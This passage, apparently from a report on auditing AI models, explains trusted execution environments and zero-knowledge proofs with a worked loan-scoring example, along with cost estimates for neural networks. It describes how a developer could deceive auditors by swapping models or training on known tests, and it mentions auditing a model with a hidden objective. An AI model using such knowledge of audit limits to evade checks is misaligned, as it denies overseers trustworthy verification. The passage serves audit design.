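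The developer also controls what the interface runs, and could connect the auditor to a different model or return gradients from a version with the troublesome part removed. An auditor with her own copy can at least be sure that all her tests ran on the same weights, while one who works through an interface needs evidence of this.

Secure hardware can supply some. The trusted execution environments that Cai and colleagues suggest for API providers protect their contents even from the computer's owner. An audit in one would go as follows:

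1. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the protected area, and the auditor loads her test program.
2. The processor computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of everything it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one she expects.
4. The program runs, and only the result that both sides agreed on leaves the protected area.

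Under this arrangement, the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the tests, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. Under the Code, signatories are already supposed to protect unreleased weights with such hardware where appropriate, so some developers may have part of what an audit would need. Charnock and colleagues point out one inconvenience: all parties still have to be online at the same time.

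The signature doesn't show that the weights are the ones the public uses. To show that, the public service would have to run in the same kind of hardware and publish its fingerprint. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracted the built-in key could sign false statements. Since only the agreed result comes out, an auditor who notices something odd would have to write another program and agree on another result to investigate it.

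### Proving a claim about hidden weights

Cryptography can replace trust in the hardware with trust in a mathematical assumption. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Charnock and colleagues name such proofs as a possible route to deeper access, citing 2024 work by Waiwitlikhit and others.

In a simple proof of this kind, a lender scores applicants by adding up weighted features. It wants to prove that it ignores postcodes without revealing the weights. For each weight w, the lender picks a random number r and publishes the remainder when 4^w × 9^r is divided by 23. This remainder is called a *commitment*.

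| Feature | Secret weight | Secret random number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Savings | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Postcode | 0 | 7 | 4 |

To prove that the postcode has no weight, the lender reveals the random number 7 from the last row. The auditor calculates 9^7, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the published value. She now knows that the committed weight is 0, but she has learned nothing about the other two weights, because for every possible weight there is a random number that would give the same commitment.

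The lender can also prove that it used these weights for a particular applicant. Suppose someone has an income of 2, savings of 1 and a postcode score of 1. Her score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 10. The lender combines the random numbers in the same way, 5 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 7 × 1 = 19, and subtracts 11, because the powers of 4 and 9 repeat after eleven steps. It gives her the score, 10, and the combined number, 8. She then makes two calculations:

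- From the commitments and her own entries, 6² × 13 × 4 = 1,872, which leaves a remainder of 9.
- From the lender's two numbers, 4^10 × 9^8, which also leaves a remainder of 9.

They match because raising a commitment to a power multiplies the hidden weight by that power, and multiplying commitments adds the hidden numbers. This lets the applicant verify a weighted sum without seeing the weights.

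With numbers this small, the lender could notice that 9 is the remainder of 4^8 and use this to pretend that a commitment contains a different weight. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find such a relation. The lender must not choose the two base numbers itself, since it could then build in a relation.

For a tool with 20 features, the auditor computes about 22 powers per applicant, which takes an ordinary computer a few milliseconds. The scores can reveal the weights, because 21 well-chosen applicants are enough to reconstruct a weighted sum. A lender can prevent this with a slightly longer proof that shows only whether a score is above the cutoff.

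The proof covers every possible applicant, which a finite number of queries can't do unless the auditor already knows the form of the tool. But the lender could still apply a secret rule after the score, such as rejecting everyone with a particular employer. The auditor can look for such rules by comparing a random sample of decisions with their proven scores. The proof also doesn't show that the applicant's entries are correct or that the weights are fair. Income could stand in for the postcode if rich and poor people live in different places.

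### The cost for a neural network

The method takes little computation because the auditor knows the applicant's entries and only the weights are secret. In a neural network, this is true of the first layer at most. In later layers, both the weights and the numbers they multiply are secret, and commitments of this kind can't be multiplied together directly. The developer needs a small extra proof for each multiplication and for each unit that replaces negative numbers with 0.

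If a language model does seven billion multiplications per token and the developer's machine can prove a million multiplications a second, proving one token takes about two hours. Proving 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 22 years on one machine, or eight days on 1,000 machines.

Mathematical shortcuts can greatly reduce this. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids of numbers takes a billion multiplications, but checking the result takes only three million. After the developer has committed to the result, the auditor picks a random column of 1,000 numbers. Multiplying the claimed result by this column should give the same answer as multiplying the second grid by the column and then multiplying the first grid by the column that produces. A wrong result almost never passes, so the developer has to prove only the check. If the whole network allowed this shortcut, the 22 years would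 shrink to about three and a half weeks, but some steps don't. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale.

These proofs show only that a single committed, hidden model gave all the answers, so the developer can't switch models halfway through. The auditor still has to choose the questions, and the limits on query access still apply.

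Some white-box claims take less computation to prove. For a loan tool with one layer of ReLUs, for example, a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input depends only on sums of the weights' absolute values. The developer could prove those sums without revealing any weight. For a million 16-bit weights, this might take around 16 million small proofs, or 16 seconds at the rate assumed above. The auditor would then have a guarantee for every input. For a deep network, the same proof would be feasible, but the limit would be too loose to use.

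Claims about training take the most computation to prove. A developer can commit to a data set and prove that it doesn't contain a certain document, but this matters only if the model was trained on that data set. To show that it was, the developer would have to prove every training step. For a model trained with 10^25 multiplications, that would take a million machines about 300,000 years at the same rate, or about 1,000 years with the shortcut for multiplying grids. For a long time yet, auditors who want to check a large model's training data will need records and someone on site.

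A zero-knowledge proof also requires the auditor to specify exactly which calculation she wants, so it suits checking a claim such as "the postcode has no weight" much better than an open-ended search such as the auditing game with the hidden objective.
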